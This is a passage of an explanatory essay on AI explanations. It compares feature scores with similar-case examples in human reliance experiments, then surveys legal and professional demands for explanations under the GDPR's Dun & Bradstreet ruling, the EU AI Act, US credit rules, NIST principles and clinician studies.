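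### Feature scores and similar cases

Experiments on feature attributions have had discouraging results. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which feature attributions made people more likely to accept a model's wrong predictions. To find out why, Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they used a model. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a biography.

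Participants judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with the model's predictions and one of two kinds of explanation. One kind was feature scores from LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one case. The other was the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer.

The model was correct on 62.5% of the cases because the researchers had deliberately included many of its errors. Participants working alone judged 61.1% of incomes and 60.0% of professions correctly. Seeing feature scores hardly changed their accuracy, which was 60.6% for incomes and 64.4% for professions. Seeing similar cases raised it to 71.1% and 71.2%, higher than either the participants or the model achieved alone.

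The difference was clearest when the model was wrong and the participant had first answered correctly. Across both tasks, people who saw feature scores kept their correct answer 13 of 31 times, compared with 24 of 38 times for those who saw similar cases. When the model had also been wrong about both similar cases, people kept their correct answer 13 of 15 times.

This success has little to do with knowing the model's strategy. Similar cases show how well the model has done on comparable people, which is a reason for extrinsic trust or distrust. They also include the true answers for those people, which feature scores do not. Participants did more than copy those answers, since copying would have made them right only 63% of the time on income and 60% on professions. But the examples also contained more information about the task than the feature scores did, so the comparison does not show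 that examples explain the model better.

The researchers call the accuracy figures exploratory, and the think-aloud recordings are at least as useful. In the biography task, participants who saw feature scores switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one ten times. In three of these cases they had no strong opinion about the answer, and in three they found the explanation reasonable. In the other four, they followed the model even though they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

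Disagreeing with an explanation also led people to abandon correct answers. In six cases across the two tasks, the participant and the model were both right, but the participant changed to a wrong answer after seeing feature scores. This happened mainly because people objected to something in the explanation, such as a feature's exact weight. Participants who saw similar cases never made this mistake. An explanation that contradicts someone's expectations is useful only if the expectation is sound and the mismatch affects the answer.

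One participant raised the problem that strategy-level explanations are meant to solve. This participant thought that other features should count differently depending on a person's occupation, but could not tell whether the model had taken this into account, because LIME scores each feature separately.

There were only 26 participants, and most had experience with machine learning. Other experiments have produced different results. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite one by Wang and Yin in which examples improved appropriate reliance less than feature scores did, although the examples and tasks were of a different kind.

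### Whether better explanations would have worked

Someone who favours strategy-level explanations could argue that a faithful account of a model's strategy might help people even if the explanations in these experiments do not. None of the studies of reliance checked whether its explanations were faithful. Reasoning traces can leave out what caused an answer, the one-sided arguments came from another model, and LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple sum.

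There is also good evidence that an explanation's design affects how much it helps. Grouping details helped people learn the rules about plants, and plain steps made errors easier to find than a plan did. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that three interactive formats let people check a model's reasoning more accurately and quickly than ordinary written steps. Changing how people use an explanation can also help. According to Chen, Liao and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) got people to rely on AI more appropriately by making them slow down and think, although participants disliked the extra effort.

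But more faithful explanations would not solve every problem. In the hiring task, people knew what the AI was missing. In four of the biography cases, they accepted the prediction after they had already rejected the explanation. In both situations, people knew about a flaw but had difficulty acting on it.

Users also can't tell whether an explanation is faithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with faithful ones. Faithfulness can change someone's decision only by changing what the explanation contains. Faithfulness would therefore matter a lot with the file-number model, but much less with a model whose wrong strategy sounds sensible.

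None of these experiments gives some users feature scores and others a faithful account of the same model's strategy, then counts how many in each group notice that the strategy is wrong. The study by Adebayo and colleagues comes closest. Concept scores helped some people reject its faulty dog classifier, but these scores treat each concept separately, so the result does not show whether people benefit from seeing how a model combines concepts.

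The bank could run such an experiment with its loan officers. It would need several models with equal test scores, some sound and some with a fault in how they combine features. One faulty model might count a guarantor in an applicant's favour if she has heavy debt but against her if she has none, so its average score for guarantors could look normal. The bank would check feature scores and rules against the models, then give half the officers the scores and the other half the rules, and ask which models they would use. It should then watch their decisions on real applications, since officers might reject a model in a questionnaire and still follow its advice at work.

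The set should also include a model with a sound strategy that the officers would not expect. If officers who see the rules reject this model as often as the faulty ones, the rules have made them more suspicious but no better at telling sound strategies from faulty ones.

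## What law and professional users ask of an explanation

The woman whom the bank refused a loan may have a legal right to an explanation. EU law can entitle her to the logic behind the decision, while US law entitles her to the main reasons for it. Professionals who use models have told researchers that they also want other information, such as where a model tends to fail.

### A refused phone contract

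The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, even though its assessment had led the operator to refuse her.

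An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, decided that the company had already done what it had to. CK sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said that the company should disclose at least four things:

- the data about CK that it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
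- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges of data that receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the company would have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The judges based this wording partly on a comparison of GDPR translations. Where the English version has "logic", the Czech has a word for "procedure" and the Polish has one for "principles". The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system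 is too complicated to explain.

### How much of the strategy the ruling covers

"Procedure and principles" sounds like a strategy, but the Court also suggested a more modest explanation. For credit profiles like CK's, the Austrian court could find it enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats this suggestion.

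To explain its refusal this way, the bank could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without the heavy debt, or with a guarantor. This would help her more than the feature scores did, but it would still describe only her case. The ruling therefore requires more than a list of features but may not require the general rule.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal standard. The Court said that if the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, the company must explain how it had reached the real one. The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation's accuracy herself, because it worried that companies could otherwise give false explanations without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice did not require this, although it confirmed that people can check whether the data about them are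 correct.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also prevents countries from making a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access, as Austrian law did. It doesn't require authorities to test explanations, but it gives them the material they would need to do so.

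Twelve days after the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to alert it to the judgment. The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR. The EU's legislators were still negotiating them this summer, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

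The right covers only decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But if a loan officer considers each application properly and uses the risk score as one piece of evidence, the applicant may have no claim to an explanation under this part of the GDPR.

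### Three articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions. It regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's credit, and distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and any ability it has to provide information that helps explain its output.

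Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, interpret its output correctly and override it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision it made using a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that providers do not have to answer these requests, but must give deployers the information they need to do so.

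In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The dates are now as follows.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | Date for credit models | Date for AI in medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | provider | deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | provider | people overseeing the system | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
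| 86 | deployer | affected person | 2 August 2026 | not covered |

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. The Omnibus sets no separate date for the article, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general date still stands. Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment and recruitment. Medical devices come under a different annex, so a patient can't use Article 86 to ask how a device arrived at her diagnosis.

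Even for credit, the right to an explanation may not help anyone yet. Under Article 111, as the Omnibus amended it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the systems' design changes significantly after the high-risk rules take effect. For credit models, that means after 2 December 2027. Read literally, this exempts every bank now using a credit model from Article 86, at least until it redesigns the model. A court might decide that the exemption covers only the technical requirements. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

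None of the three articles specifies a level of explanation. The "main elements" of a decision could be a rule or just a list of the features that most influenced it. Austria's social ministry has published a 60-page legal opinion on Article 86 alone, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*.

### Up to four reasons in the United States

US credit law is more specific and requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against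 her.

The bank could therefore tell the applicant in a letter that its reasons were her debt, her lack of a guarantor, her overdrafts and her late bills. The letter would be specific and true, but she might still think each factor counted separately.

The commentary also describes acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. Both methods are simple feature attributions that suit a conventional scorecard. A model that combines factors has no separate points for each one, so the lender first has to calculate a score for each factor. The choice of comparison group can change which reasons appear in the letter, as it changed the scores for debt and the missing guarantor.

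In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders who use them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. This came close to requiring lenders to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

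The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau did not dispute what the documents said. Its policy was to stop issuing guidance, and it planned to review whether to reinstate any of them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) also describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The circular only interpreted existing law, so lenders who use AI still have to give specific principal reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's guidance on how that duty applies to models that are hard to explain.

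### Meaningful and accurate

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates two qualities that these laws tend to combine. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as NIST IR 8312, Phillips and colleagues propose that an AI system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes
- make these explanations meaningful, so that the intended audience can understand them
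- make them accurate, so that they correctly reflect why the system produced an output or how it works
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output

Lenders and hospitals don't have to follow these principles, but the principles help explain what went wrong in CK's case. The Court of Justice required an explanation that was both accurate and easy to understand. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that lost her the contract. Few customers could have understood the formula that the expert wanted, although it would have been accurate.

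NIST also separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. The bank could accurately explain a bad decision, such as a refusal based on a file number. Phillips and colleagues recognize that an explanation's accuracy can conflict with its meaningfulness, because a detailed account may be more accurate but harder for some audiences to use. Different audiences find different things meaningful, so a single explanation may not suit the applicant, the loan officer and the auditor.

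### What clinicians say they want

Cai and colleagues (2019), in *"Hello AI"*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides why the network had reached a particular diagnosis, the pathologists wanted to know its known strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to achieve, and its point of view, as they might want to know whether a colleague tends to grade tumours severely.

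These are questions about the model in general, so feature scores for one patient would not answer them. Most of them aren't about strategy either. A pathologist can learn from a model's test results where it often fails, without knowing how it combines information.

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine what they needed from explanations. The clinicians wanted to see which features had led to a prediction so that they could compare the model's decision with their own judgement, particularly when the two disagreed. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A plausible explanation could seem to serve that purpose as well as a faithful one.

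Both studies relied on interviews, which can reveal what matters to people but not how common a view is. Both also predate the language models that many clinicians use now. More importantly, clinicians may ask for explanations that don't improve their decisions.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. Some saw a model's predictions alone, and others also saw heatmaps on the patients' chest X-rays. For some cases, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

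| Help from AI | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The biased model lowered it by 11 points, and adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heatmaps allowed the kind of comparison that the clinicians in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study had asked to make, but they gave little protection against a faulty model. However, a heatmap can't show a rule such as "predict pneumonia if the patient is over 80", so the experiment does not show whether explaining the biased model's strategy would have helped more.

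### Disclosure without approval

None of these rules requires a model to use a strategy that experts or applicants would expect. In CK's case, the expert wanted the company to disclose CK's address and sex if it had used them. Nobody asked the Court of Justice whether these are sensible grounds for deciding if someone can pay €10 a month, and it did not comment.

The commentary on Regulation B is more explicit. A lender must disclose the actual reason for a refusal, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her creditworthiness. Under that rule, the bank could use the file number as long as it told applicants that it had.

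The law prohibits some strategies. US lenders may not discriminate by race, sex or marital status, and the GDPR restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require new high-risk credit models to be appropriately accurate and robust, which the file-number model is not. These rules exclude discriminatory, intrusive or unreliable strategies, but they allow lenders and hospitals to use a model that works in an unfamiliar way. This is reasonable if experts' expectations are sometimes wrong.

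Disclosure can still put pressure on a lender to change its model. A bank will probably look for another model if it has to tell thousands of people that it refused them because of their file numbers.

### What each reader can do with a strategy

The refused applicant can use a strategy-level explanation to correct a mistake, challenge the decision or improve her chances next time. If the bank has wrongly recorded that she has no guarantor, she can see from the rule that correcting that entry would get her the loan. A shorter statement of which changes would have reversed the decision may serve these purposes almost as well. But she sees only her own case and can't run the model, so she can't tell whether the bank's explanation is faithful or whether other people get different treatment.

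A loan officer sees many applicants and often has information about them that the model lacks. She can use the rule to recognize cases it wasn't made for, such as an applicant whose guarantor has just lost his job. She needs an explanation that is quick to read and easy to remember. She also needs permission to overrule the model, because otherwise she can explain the decision to the applicant but not change it.

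An auditor can compare the explanation with the model itself by changing the inputs, testing whether the stated rule holds for thousands of applicants, and looking for groups that the model treats worse. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, can order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises and to explain them. It can also fine companies that give it misleading information. If the bank gives debt as the reason in its letters but its model uses file numbers, an auditor with this access can find out by changing the file number and running the model again.
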